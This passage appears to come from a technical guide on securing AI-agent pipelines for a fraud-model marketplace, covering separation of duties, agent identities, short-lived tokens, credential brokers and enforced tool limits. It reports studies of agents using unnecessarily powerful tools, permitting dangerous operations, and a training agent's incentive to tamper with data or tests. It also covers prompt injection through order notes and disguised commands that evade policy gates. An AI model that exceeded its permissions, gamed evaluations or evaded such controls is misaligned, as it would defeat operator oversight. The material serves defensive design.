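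Static separation stops a person from holding two conflicting permissions at once, but not from holding one after the other. In an example from Li and colleagues, Bob places an order, loses the permission to order, and then receives the permission to pay, so he can pay for his own order. At the marketplace, Ana could train a candidate on Monday, change jobs on Tuesday and approve the same candidate on Wednesday. Agents make this more likely, because an administrator can give an agent a new role in seconds. Li and colleagues suggest closing unfinished tasks when someone loses a permission, or keeping a history for those tasks. The marketplace should keep a history for every candidate, even if its roles are otherwise static.

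The word "dynamic" can also mislead buyers of access-control software. The US standard for role-based access control uses it for a rule that stops a user from activating two conflicting roles in the same session. Li and colleagues point out that the user can finish one session, start another with the second role, and complete the task alone. An agent that opens a new session for every job would therefore satisfy the rule even if it performed both roles.

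### When the team is too small

Three people can follow all ten rules in the conflict table if none of them can assign roles alone. Two people can't, because writing data, training and evaluating all conflict with one another. One person working alone breaks all ten rules, while two people can break as few as two if one prepares data, trains and publishes and the other evaluates, sets policy and approves.

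GAO accepts that some teams are too small to separate duties and tells their managers to design other controls. Managers who can't prevent a problem should detect it sooner and more reliably. The Massachusetts Comptroller's *How can you support segregation of duties with limited staff?* recommends secondary reviews and "at least two sets of eyes".

A founder who runs a fraud model alone could ask an outsider, such as an analyst at a partner company, to approve each release. The analyst needs to see the test results and have the power to approve, but doesn't need customer data or a copy of the model. A founder who owns the cloud account can usually remove the approval step, though, and then release the model alone. Releases would require two people only if a service that the founder doesn't administer enforced the approval. Even without that, the step has some value, because the founder would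 have to remove it deliberately and the analyst would probably notice when the requests stopped.

An enforced delay gives other people time to object. The founder could set each model to go live 24 hours after approval, with an automatic message to the analyst, who can stop the release. The delay takes up a seventh of the time a weekly model is useful, which seems acceptable. It achieves nothing if nobody reads the messages, and very little if the founder can shorten it at will.

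A public log lets people outside the company see that something changed, although they can't block the change. The log should update automatically, since xAI's published prompts fell out of date when the company stopped updating them. Publishing a fraud model's blocking threshold would help fraudsters stay under it. The founder could instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each policy file, a short code that changes whenever the file does, and show the file itself only to an auditor. The auditor could then detect whether the founder had rewritten a policy after the fact.

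The remaining option is to review releases afterwards. GAO notes that reviewers are more objective when they aren't responsible for the work, and that detecting a problem helps only if someone corrects it in time. For a model that changes weekly, a quarterly review could leave a fault in place for 13 releases. A quick look at each release before the next one would help more than a thorough audit every few months, provided the founder keeps the previous model ready to restore.

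Of these measures, an outside approver comes closest to real separation, because a bad model can't go live until someone else has approved it. The others give weaker protection, but a team of two could use them to compensate for the two rules it has to break.

### Access in an emergency

Even a well-staffed operator sometimes has to act before the right person can be reached. Suppose a fraud ring strikes on a Saturday and neither Ben nor his stand-in responds. Without a planned way to act, someone will probably borrow a powerful credential, and may keep it. NIST allows for an audited override of access controls if the organisation has defined beforehand which roles can use it and under what conditions. It also warns organisations to weigh the risks of two-person approval where public safety depends on an immediate response.

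The marketplace could give the on-call engineer an emergency role that lets them lower the blocking threshold, down to a fixed minimum, for two hours. The role should allow nothing else, because an engineer who could also approve models or assign roles could again do everything alone for as long as the emergency lasted. Activating the role should immediately alert Ben and someone outside the engineer's team, and the engineer should not be able to silence the alert, edit the log or extend the two hours.

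NIST wants emergency accounts to switch off automatically after a set time, without waiting for an administrator to disable them. The engineer's change needs a time limit as well. Otherwise the access would end on Saturday evening while the new threshold kept blocking customers for weeks. A good default is for the old threshold to return on Monday unless Ben approves the new one.

NIST distinguishes these accounts from accounts of last resort, which stay available permanently in case the normal systems fail. The marketplace also needs an account of last resort, for failures such as a login service outage. Chen and Ben could each hold part of the password, so that neither can use the account alone, and any login to it should alert the rest of the company.

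On the next working day, someone other than the engineer should read the log, check that the situation met the written conditions, and confirm that the role is closed. The reviewer should also count how often the role is used. One use a year suggests the role is working as intended, but if someone activates it most weekends, the marketplace has given that person a permanent power to change policy and should find another approver.

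## Giving each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials

Dividing the powers among several people only works if the marketplace's systems can tell their agents apart. As long as every agent logs in with retrain-bot's key, the training store can't give only one of them write access. Each agent needs its own identity and short-lived credentials, so that a thief who copies a credential can't keep using it for months.

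### Whose name ends up in the log

Suppose an agent deletes half the fraud labels from the training store overnight. The identity it used determines what Ben can learn from the log in the morning.

The agent may have been using a person's account. Perhaps Ana gave it her password, or ran it on her laptop, where it could use everything she was logged in to. The log then shows that Ana deleted the labels, even if the agent did it. She can't use the log to clear herself, and if she did delete them, she can blame the agent. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post that draws on public comments about agents, describes giving agents people's credentials as already common. This practice undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something even if they deny it.

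When agents share a service account (an account for programs) such as retrain-bot, the log doesn't show which agent or person acted. Microsoft warns in guidance from July 2026 that shared secrets also make it slow to revoke an agent's access. At the marketplace, cancelling the key to stop one agent would stop all of them. Bradshaw (2026) imagines a purchasing agent in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* that a team puts on an existing service account to save time. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that break company policy and altered bank details for suppliers. They have chat traces and tool logs, but no named person had accepted responsibility for the agent.

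If the data agent has its own identity, the log shows that it deleted the labels, and a register of agents shows who is responsible for that agent. Microsoft recommends recording a named owner and an explicit purpose for each agent. Giving an agent its own identity works well for scheduled jobs, where nobody asks for a particular run, but less well for an agent that takes requests from several people, because the log doesn't show whose request led to the deletion.

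The last option is for the agent to use its own identity on a person's behalf. The log then records both identities, such as the data agent acting for Ben. The training store can check both Ben's permissions and the agent's, and allow only what both may do. This check closes the gap that let a junior analyst publish through retrain-bot. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes one version for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines. The agent makes its request under the person's permissions, and the audit log records both identities.

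Even this log can be misleading. If a fraudster hides instructions in an order's notes and the agent follows them, the entry still shows Ben's name, even though he asked for something else. Investigators have good reason to start with the person whose authority the agent used, but that person may not be at fault.

The marketplace needs the last two options: agents' own identities for the weekly steps, and on-behalf access when someone asks for a change. Advice differs on how long an identity should last. The Coalition for Secure AI's *agentic identity and access control* (2026) proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity that depends on verifiable facts, such as a signature of its current code and model. Microsoft would keep the identity stable and limit how long its rights last. A stable identity suits a weekly job better, since Ben can look up everything the training agent did last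 month. The marketplace can still record the code and model version with each login, which would reveal whether someone had swapped the model behind the agent.

### Getting a token without storing a key

An agent with its own identity still has to prove that identity. Chen could create a key file for each agent, but each file would be as easy to steal as retrain-bot's. It is safer for the agent to store no key and instead get a token, a credential that a system issues for a limited time. When the weekly training job starts, it gets its token as follows.

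1. The platform that runs the job signs a statement about it: which company it belongs to, which job it is and which version of the code it is running. The platform uses a private signing key that the job never sees.
2. The job sends the statement to the token service of the system it wants to use, in this case the marketplace's cloud provider.
3. The token service checks the signature using the platform's public key. It then checks the issuer (is this a platform that the marketplace trusts?), the audience (is the statement addressed to this cloud provider?) and the claims (is this the fraud-training job, running the approved code?). It also checks that the statement hasn't expired.
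4. If everything matches a rule that Chen wrote in advance, the service issues a token for the training agent. The token allows it to read the training store and save candidates, and it expires after an hour.

If the job outlasts its token, it repeats the exchange to get a new one. When the job ends, the platform stops signing statements about it, and the last token soon expires.

The signed statement usually follows OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "log in with Google" buttons. It builds on OAuth, a standard for issuing tokens that give a program limited access. Roughly, OpenID Connect establishes who is making a request, and an OAuth token specifies what they may do.

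The claims need the most care. Many companies rent the same platform, so a rule that checked only the issuer and the audience could admit another company's job. Admitting any of the marketplace's jobs would be nearly as bad, because Ana's training job could then get the publishing agent's token. Anyone who can edit the file that defines a job can also act as that job's agent, so the file needs as much protection as a key. The whole arrangement also relies on the platform, because anyone who stole its signing key could impersonate every job it runs.

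A company that runs jobs on its own machines and in several clouds may have no single platform that can issue signed identities to all of them. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for this case. Software such as SPIRE checks facts about a running program, including which machine and account it runs on, and gives it a signed identity document. The document contains the program's name, which combines the organisation and a path, much like "marketplace/fraud/trainer".

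SPIFFE predates AI agents, and Uber, Stripe and Netflix run it in production, according to *AIP* (2026), which proposes a separate identity protocol for agents. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that the payments company Block uses SPIFFE in production together with OAuth. *AIP* argues that SPIFFE's certificates take too long to issue for short-lived agents, and that its identities don't carry over between agent protocols. Neither problem matters much for a weekly job that runs for hours inside one company. If the marketplace runs everything in one cloud, the provider's built-in job identities are enough, and SPIRE would only add a system for Chen to maintain.

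### Passing on a person's authority

An agent acting on a person's behalf needs one more step, OAuth token exchange. Suppose Ben asks his policy agent to raise the blocking threshold. Ben's login token covers everything he can do, so a trusted service exchanges it for a narrower one that only lets the agent edit the policy file. The new token names Ben as the person and the agent as the actor in separate fields, so both appear in the log. The agent should never hold Ben's original token, because it could then do anything Ben can.

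If the policy agent hands part of the work to another agent, that agent needs its own new credential. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a broker that issues a new token at every handover. Each token is short-lived, covers only the part of the work handed over, and works only for the agent that receives it. The broker logs the chain of handovers back to the person, and cancelling a token also cancels those issued further down the chain.

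This requires the broker to be available for every handover. *AIP* favours tokens whose permissions an agent can narrow without the broker before passing them on. JSON Web Tokens, the common format, don't allow this because any edit breaks the signature. Tokens that agents can narrow would help when agents from different companies work together without a shared broker. The marketplace has five agents and one token service, so it loses little by going back to the service each time, and it gets a single log of every handover.

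### NIST's project and the unfinished standards

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) is a concept paper for a possible project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds and documents example security systems. Much of the paper consists of questions, such as what information an agent's identity should include and whether that should be fixed or change with the task. Others cover what counts as strong authentication for an agent, how to issue, update and cancel its keys, and how agents act on behalf of people. There are also questions about how to keep tamper-proof logs of what agents do and intend, and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads hijacks its behaviour.

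The hardest question is probably how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. It is easier to answer for a weekly pipeline than for most, because the steps are the same every week and Chen can list the permissions each one needs.

Booth and colleagues mostly propose adapting existing standards, including OpenID Connect, OAuth, SPIFFE and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools. They also list SCIM, which creates and removes accounts across systems, and NGAC, the access-control model that Tan and Ray analysed. One of their three suggested use cases is software development and deployment, including automated pipelines that use agents, which is close to what the marketplace does. The project would exclude agents from untrusted outside sources, at least at first.

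The comment period closed on April 2. In a November 10 conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) reported over 600 formal responses and still described the demonstration project as planned. The NCCoE has published a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI"). By mid-November, the NCCoE had not yet released a draft project description. NIST followed its August blog post with a second, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), on October 27. So anyone building a pipeline now has NIST's questions and general advice, but no worked example to copy.

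Guidance on tokens themselves is firmer. On September 15, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting them from misuse. The guidelines cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens, and are mainly for US government agencies and cloud providers (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*).

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has made less progress on agents specifically. *AIP* reviewed four IETF drafts from early 2026. One combined existing standards into a general model, but its authorization section read "TODO Security". Another tied an agent's identity to its owner's but didn't cover longer chains of delegation. A third added agent-specific fields to ordinary tokens, and the fourth dealt with creating and removing agents' accounts. *AIP* argues for its own protocol, so finding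 gaps helps its case, and drafts change quickly. But some basic work was unfinished in November, when *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) noted that the method for using a SPIFFE identity to log in to an OAuth server was still an IETF draft.

Buyers should be careful with products that advertise OAuth support. MCP's version of OAuth requires a safeguard called PKCE, which ensures that only the program that began a login can complete it. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that PKCE doesn't establish which agent that program is. MCP has other mechanisms for identifying the agent, including an extension that lets agents hold their own credentials, and a buyer should ask whether the product uses them. The marketplace doesn't need to wait for the drafts, because OpenID Connect, OAuth token exchange and SPIFFE are published standards.

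### Keeping keys out of the model's context

Some outside services still accept only a fixed key. Suppose the marketplace's card payment processor is one of them, and the data agent needs the processor's list of chargebacks every week. The easy solution is to paste the key into the agent's instructions, which puts the key in the model's context, the text a model can see while it works.

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) describe in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* how the key can then be copied into the conversation history, logs, the agent's stored memory, code that the agent writes and error messages. Many of these systems are built to store text and make it easy to find, so deleting the original message achieves little. A prompt injection could also lead the model to reveal the key. At the marketplace, anyone who places an order could put one in the delivery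 note, which the data agent will read.

A credential broker is a separate program that holds the key and makes the call for the agent. This is a better defence than telling the model to keep the key secret, which isn't reliable. The data agent requests last week's chargebacks from the broker and names the connection it wants to use. The broker checks that this agent may use that connection, adds the key, sends the request to the payment company's fixed address and returns the answer without the key.

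*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare system that runs a small broker beside each agent. An audit had found keys in start-up scripts and settings files, some of which any user of the machine could read. The broker removes the need for those copies. It also limits how often an agent can call a service, where its requests can go and how large they can be. Someone who hijacks an agent can still send requests through the broker, but can't take the key and use it elsewhere.

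Kenney and colleagues tested a broker of this kind, Corvic Security Vault, on September 27, 2026. All five researchers work for Corvic AI, which makes the vault, and they ran the tests in their own account. They placed test code where an agent's code would normally run, gave it access to one connection at a time, and checked whether it could find the key. In the main test, the code called GitHub without supplying a key, and GitHub accepted the call, so the vault must have added one. The code couldn't find the key in its settings, the usual file locations, or the requests it had prepared. The key also didn't appear in replies from outside services that repeat back whatever they receive. All 16 security checks matched the researchers' predictions.

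The other connection, to an economic data service, failed because the vault put the key in the wrong part of the request. Nothing leaked, but the failure left GitHub as the only service where a successful call showed that the vault was supplying a key.

The result is good evidence that the vault hides a key under ordinary conditions, but weaker evidence that it would hide one from a determined attacker, because the researchers ran only a short, fixed list of checks. They didn't test whether a service could capture the key by redirecting a request, or what would happen if someone took over the destination itself. With the vault added, the researchers' own risk scores, on a scale up to 25, fell from 25 to 4 for a key pasted into a prompt, but only from 20 to 15 for a connection with too many permissions. An agent with no key can still ask the broker to do something harmful, so the operator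 also has to limit what an authenticated agent may do.

A broker also keeps many keys in one place. Kenney and colleagues cite a 2024 incident in which Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, detected unauthorised access to secrets its users had stored there and advised them to replace their credentials. The marketplace should therefore use short-lived tokens wherever a service accepts them, and use the broker only for services that don't.

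### The marketplace's five identities

The marketplace can now replace retrain-bot with five identities. Ana keeps only training, and Dalia, an engineer, takes over data and publishing. In the table, the permitted caller is the job or person that may obtain a token for that agent.

| Agent | Responsible person | Permitted caller | Token lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Dalia | The weekly data job | 60 minutes |
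| Training | Ana | The training job, running approved code | 60 minutes, renewable until the job ends |
| Evaluation | Ben | The evaluation job, once there is a new candidate | 30 minutes |
| Policy and approval | Ben | Ben, after logging in, for a single change or decision | 15 minutes |
| Publishing | Dalia | The release job, once Ben has approved a candidate | 15 minutes |

Agents that can affect customers within minutes get the shortest-lived credentials. The training agent's credentials last longer because its work takes hours and Ben still checks it. Only the policy and approval agent acts on someone's behalf, so its log entries name both the agent and Ben.

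Chen writes the rules behind the permitted-caller column, and one bad edit could let the training job obtain publishing tokens. Changing these rules amounts to assigning roles, so it needs the same confirmation by a second person.

### A 15-minute token and a 90-day key

If Chen had instead given the publishing agent a fixed key and replaced it every 90 days, a key stolen at a random moment would have kept working for 45 days on average. That is 8,640 times as long as a 15-minute token stolen at a random moment before it expires, which would work for another seven and a half minutes on average.

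An attacker also has much less time to steal a working token. The marketplace publishes about 13 models in 90 days. With one token per release, a valid token exists for a little over three hours in total, compared with 2,160 hours for the key. This matters most for credentials that leak into logs or backups, because people tend to find those days later, when the token has expired but the key probably still works.

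The ratio of 8,640 somewhat exaggerates the benefit, because it applies only if nobody notices the theft. If Chen noticed after two days and cancelled the key, the thief would have had about 400 times as long as with the token. A thief may not need long anyway, because pointing the checkout at a different model takes seconds. Short lifetimes work best against stolen copies. They do much less against an intruder who has taken over the release job and can get fresh tokens for as long as it runs.

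A stolen token is harder to use if it works only for the program that received it. NIST's August post recommends DPoP (Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession), in which the program signs each request with a private key it never shares. A thief who finds the token in a log but doesn't have the key can't produce the signature.

Short-lived tokens have drawbacks too. Many systems check only a token's signature and expiry time, so they keep accepting it after Chen has disabled the agent. With a 15-minute token, the agent may keep its access for up to 15 minutes, whereas Chen can often cancel a fixed key at once. The agents also depend on the token service. If that service fails, the weekly retraining can wait, but switching back from a bad model can't, which is one reason to keep an account of last resort.

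For most pipelines, these drawbacks are small compared with the risk of a leaked key that works for weeks. Replacing keys regularly doesn't remove that risk, and the replacement can fail, as it did at Cline. Once the five new identities work, Chen should cancel retrain-bot's key and delete every copy. NIST warns that agents may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. If the old key still worked, any agent that found it would have all six powers.

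## Enforcing an agent's limits outside the model

The marketplace's five agents now have separate identities and short-lived tokens, but the tokens also need narrow permissions. If Chen lets the training agent write anywhere in the cloud account, whoever steals its 60-minute token can change anything in the account for up to an hour. Chen therefore has to decide what each agent may do, and something other than the agent has to enforce those limits, because a model can misread its instructions or follow instructions from a stranger.

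### Why agents tend to get every tool

A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. Nobody can write that list for a general-purpose agent, because the permissions it needs depend on the task. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking a browser agent to comment on one issue in GitLab, a site for managing code. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs permission to write.

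Developers often deal with this by giving the agent all its access at the start. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, describe a coding assistant that logs in to GitHub with a common kind of access token. The assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools.

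Spare permissions matter because agents sometimes use them unnecessarily. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks, each with three narrow tools and three more powerful ones. Any of the six tools could do the job. Six of the models used a powerful tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of cases, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Failures made this more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 cases, but turned to one in 13 cases after one narrow tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed. The failures were temporary faults, such as connection errors, unrelated to permissions. Newer models may do better, but a data agent that meets a timeout could easily behave the same way.

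*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that it is easier to fit permissions to each task for agents than for people. Companies give people permissions by job role because nobody could adjust a person's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when it assigns the work, and no agent, however capable, can misuse a credential that the system never issued. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns of a weak point in working out permissions this way, which is that a manipulated prompt may request broader permissions than the user intended. For the marketplace's fixed weekly steps, Chen can work out the permissions once and have someone check them.

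### Cutting permissions down to recorded use

Chen can set the permissions for one agent at a time.

1. Create the agent's live identity with no permissions at all.
2. Run the agent in a test environment, a copy of the pipeline with invented orders and no connection to the live site. The agent can have broad access there because it can't harm anyone.
3. Record every call the agent makes over several full runs, including a run that fails and restarts.
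4. Go through the record with the person responsible for the agent, and grant the live identity only the calls it needs, on specific folders and tables.
5. Grant reading and writing separately, and allow writing only where the agent's output belongs.
6. Repeat the test with the new permissions, and add anything missing one item at a time.

Cloud providers can automate part of this. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* describes a tool that reads the activity log and drafts a policy containing the permissions an identity used between two dates. AWS's *Generating a policy based on access activity* explains that for some services, the tool detects only that the identity used the service, so the administrator has to add the specific actions. An administrator in a hurry could easily add both read and write access when doing this.

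A record of use also misses rare needs, such as restoring the previous model after a bad release, unless someone triggers them in the test. It also includes calls the agent made but didn't need. If the data agent once searched customer messages while looking for a missing refund, and Chen grants everything in the record, the agent gets permanent permission to search those messages. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) notes that a fixed set of permissions can leave out access the task requires while granting unrelated access to something sensitive.

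After the review, the data agent can read orders and chargebacks but write only to the training store. The evaluation agent can read candidates and test orders but write only its results, so it can't relabel an order that a candidate got wrong.

The design of the tools matters as much as the permissions. In an October 2026 guide, Microsoft advises developers not to give an agent a tool that can run any database query if the agent only needs to fetch an invoice. The guide's example agent may read one approved invoice at a time, up to 20 times per run, and may not list, upload, overwrite or delete files. At the marketplace, a tool that returns last week's chargebacks would be better for the data agent than open access to the database. *Authorization Architectures* also proposes limiting the arguments an agent may pass to each tool, the data it gets back and the permissions it can give another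 agent.

### When the only limit is an instruction

Writing limits into an agent's prompt is much less work, but the agent may not follow them. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, published in September 2026, independent researcher Qishuai Jing told Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra to get explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had each model judge each of 150 proposed actions five times. The models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. Depending on the model, all five answers agreed in only about half to 70% of cases, even with the setting that controls randomness at zero.

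The 78.1% needs careful interpretation because Jing counted a request for approval as permission, assuming that an agent working alone could grant its own request. GPT-6 Astra asked for approval in about a third of its decisions and still scored 100% on the dangerous operations. If Ben had been there to answer, fewer of those operations would have gone ahead. The assumption suits a pipeline that runs overnight under one account, though, and asking for approval only helps if something makes the model wait for the answer.

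### Four roles and 313 tests

Jing's alternative divides the work among four roles. A planner, which is the agent, drafts an action. A policy gate checks the action against 17 written rules and allows it, refuses it or asks a person, counting no reply as a refusal. An executor checks the approval again and carries out the action. An auditor reviews the log on a schedule. The gate is an ordinary program with no language model in it, so persuasive wording has no effect on its decisions. The agent can't write to the gate, the rules or the log.

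The agent can submit an action as a shell command or as a structured request with a named operation and full file paths. Structured requests are easier to check because the agent can write the same shell command in many ways.

Jing tested the design on 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised dangerous operations, 31 attempts to tamper with or misuse an approval, and 32 deliberate faults, such as removing the rules file, to test whether the system would refuse when it couldn't check an action. Jing compared eight variants, from running every command directly to running the full design inside an operating-system sandbox, which limits the files a program can change. Four of the variants show most of the effect. Five of the disguised commands could never have run, which leaves 117.

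| Variant | Disguised attacks that succeeded, of 117 | Ordinary tasks refused, of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 115 (98.3%) | 0 |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 51 (43.6%) | 0 |
| Full design | 36 (30.8%) | 0 |
| Full design with sandbox | 9 (7.7%) | 6 (11.1%) |

The sandbox stopped three-quarters of the attacks that got past the full design. The gate's rules depend on recognising a dangerous command, and an attacker can reword one until the rules no longer match it. The sandbox applies when a program tries to change a file, so the command's wording matters much less. An operator that copied the four roles without the sandbox should expect something closer to 30.8%.

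The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing also ran 94 of the disguised commands against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, 5 (7.6%) took effect. The simulation had predicted none of these five successes, so the similar rates overstate how well it matches the real sandbox. One of the five deleted a file outside the agent's workspace, which the sandbox should have prevented. A direct comparison gives better evidence that the sandbox works. Of 88 commands, 45 that the sandbox had refused went through when it was switched off, and none that it had allowed were then blocked.

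The six refused tasks, by contrast, look largely avoidable. Jing traced them to a temporary folder that the gate allowed agents to write to but the sandbox didn't.

### Approvals for exact bytes, usable once

Suppose Ben approves a candidate model at 10:00 and the publishing agent copies it to the live servers at 10:15. If the approval refers only to "this week's fraud model", anyone who can write to the candidate's folder can replace the file during those 15 minutes, and the replacement goes live with Ben's approval.

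An early version of Jing's system had this flaw, because it checked the description of an approved action but not the file that would run. In the corrected version, the gate takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the file when it approves the action. The executor takes another just before running the file and refuses to run it if the two differ. Adding the executor's check raised the number of tampering attempts blocked from 19 of 31 (61.3%) to 28 of 31 (90.3%). In a separate test with real files, two of seven attempts deleted a decoy file before the correction, and none of the seven ran after the correction.

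An approval also has to expire after one use. Jing's system at first blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval, and blocked all of them once approvals were single-use. Jing has the executor mark each approval as used, because a separate clean-up step could fail and leave the approval valid.

The marketplace needs both fingerprints and single-use approvals. If it only checked fingerprints, someone could reuse an old approval to bring back a model that Ben approved in March and withdrew in April, since its bytes haven't changed. Someone could also use Ben's approval on a different file if the marketplace only limited each approval to one use. The drawback is that Ben may have to approve a candidate again if publishing fails halfway.

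Jing found both flaws and two others by running attacks, after design reviews had missed them. One of the others was a coding error that made the gate refuse all requests of certain kinds, so the system appeared stricter than it was. The tests also showed that the log could lose entries when several programs wrote to it at once, which matters for audits.

The study is limited because Jing designed both the system and the tests, although Jing fixed the test cases before evaluating any version. Jing also ran everything on one Windows computer and left out collusion between agents, which is a serious gap because agents can approve one another's requests. Jing did not test what happens when an agent tries to persuade a person to give it wider access.

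### Stopping agents from widening their own access

A gate can't restrict an agent that can rewrite the gate's rules. L3M, the system in which Eisenach and colleagues stopped agents from granting themselves authority, enforces its limits through the agents' tools. Any tool that reaches files or the network needs a matching permission token, which the system creates when the agent starts and the agent can't forge. If the agent has no network permission, the network tool doesn't appear in its list of tools. The agent can write new tools, but they can use only the tokens the agent already has.

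L3M also allows an operator to split software builds between two agents: a builder that can write and compile code but can't run the result, and a runner that receives the finished program by fingerprint and can run it but not change it. A hijacked builder can still produce a harmful program, but the program can't run until someone hands it to the runner. Compiling code can run some of it, so the builder still needs a sandbox. This split is optional, whereas the ban on self-granting always applies. The marketplace's split between training and publishing is similar.

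The restrictions reduce performance considerably. Eisenach and colleagues tested L3M on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, with three attempts at each. L3M solved 41.7% when its agent could run shell commands, but 27.0% when the agent had only tools whose effects L3M could undo or had limited in advance. The researchers also stress that a hijacked agent can still do harm within its permissions.

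The operating system's kernel, the core program that controls access to everything else, can enforce the same kind of limit. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026), the agent ran in a compartment connected only to the functions its task needed. Under attack, the model tried 2,095 calls to other functions, and the kernel blocked them all.

Fixed limits like these suit tasks that someone can describe in advance. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes a system for tasks that change as the agent works. Its rules restrict both the tools an agent can call and the arguments it can pass, so a rule can allow messages to Alice but to nobody else. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A separate logic solver then checks whether a change would allow any call that the old rules blocked. Changes that only narrow access take effect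 at once, while changes that widen it need approval. An attacker who fools the language model can therefore get it to propose a wider rule, but not to apply one without approval.

In the latest version of their paper, Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, Agent Security Bench. In both tests, they automatically approved every request for wider access to imitate a careless user. With a person reviewing the rules, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval.

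Progent offers less extra protection to models that already resist these attacks. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), two newer models resisted all 20 attacks in a small AgentDojo test without any defence. Adding a strict list of allowed actions therefore couldn't improve security in that test, and it cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient.

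### What refusals cost

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured the effect of such limits on 12 coding agents across 89 tasks. Their strictest policy limited network access, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. Every agent did worse under it. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 percentage points. Grok 4.5's fell by only 7.1 points, but its cost per task rose by 167.3%. Seven tasks were impossible under the policy because they required something it banned.

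Most of the extra failures came from agents that ran out of time or finished with a wrong answer. The agents rarely gave up early. Davidovich and colleagues hadn't told them about the restrictions, so each limit looked to them like an ordinary error. Describing an agent's limits in its prompt may therefore help, even though the prompt can't enforce them.

People often respond to permission requests by removing the limits that trigger them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission requests. It also reports that 62% of users had at some point switched off the checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers caught a planted dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from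 about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Even so, the drop over a session suggests that frequent requests make people less careful. An automated check can reduce the number of requests, but one that missed 11% of dangerous commands still needs firm limits behind it. A sandbox enforces such limits without requests, though Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as high-maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability.

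The marketplace has an advantage over a general-purpose assistant because its weekly job repeats the same actions. Most wrong refusals should therefore appear in the test environment, and Chen can correct each one once. A general-purpose assistant keeps getting new tasks, which lead to new refusals. If a system wrongly refused 11.1% of legitimate actions at random, a weekly job with 20 actions would hit at least one refusal in about nine weeks out of ten.

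Some refusals will still stop a live job, and Chen will be tempted to restore broad access to finish it on time. Parkinson and colleagues propose letting an agent borrow extra permissions for a limited time, within bounds its owner has set. If the agent borrows repeatedly, the owner should reconsider its normal permissions. They haven't yet tested the idea, but a simple version would suit the marketplace. When a job stops, the person responsible for the agent could request the one missing permission for that run only, and the usual second person would confirm the grant. If the same request comes up three weeks in a row, Chen should consider adding the permission to the role.

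## Separating retraining from data collection and evaluation

The training agent has a clearer reason to exceed its permissions than the marketplace's other four agents. People judge its work mainly by one score, which it could raise by changing the data or the test instead of building a better model. To prevent both, Chen can give the agent a frozen copy of the data with an identifier, let it write only to its own output area, and block it from seeing the hidden test set or changing the scoring code.

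| Agent | Can read | Can write | Cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Orders and chargebacks | New training sets | Change a finished training set or write test orders |
| Training | One frozen training set and the approved training code | Its own output folder | See test orders, edit the scoring code or reach the internet |
| Evaluation | Candidates, test orders and the scoring code | Its own results | Change a candidate, the test orders or the scoring code |

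When the data agent finishes a set, the training store should compute the set's fingerprint and refuse all further changes, even from the data agent. Dalia can then correct a mistake only by issuing a new set with a new fingerprint. If the training agent instead read from a folder called "latest" while the data agent was still correcting labels there, the job would pick up some old labels and some new ones, and nobody could later establish what the candidate had learned from.

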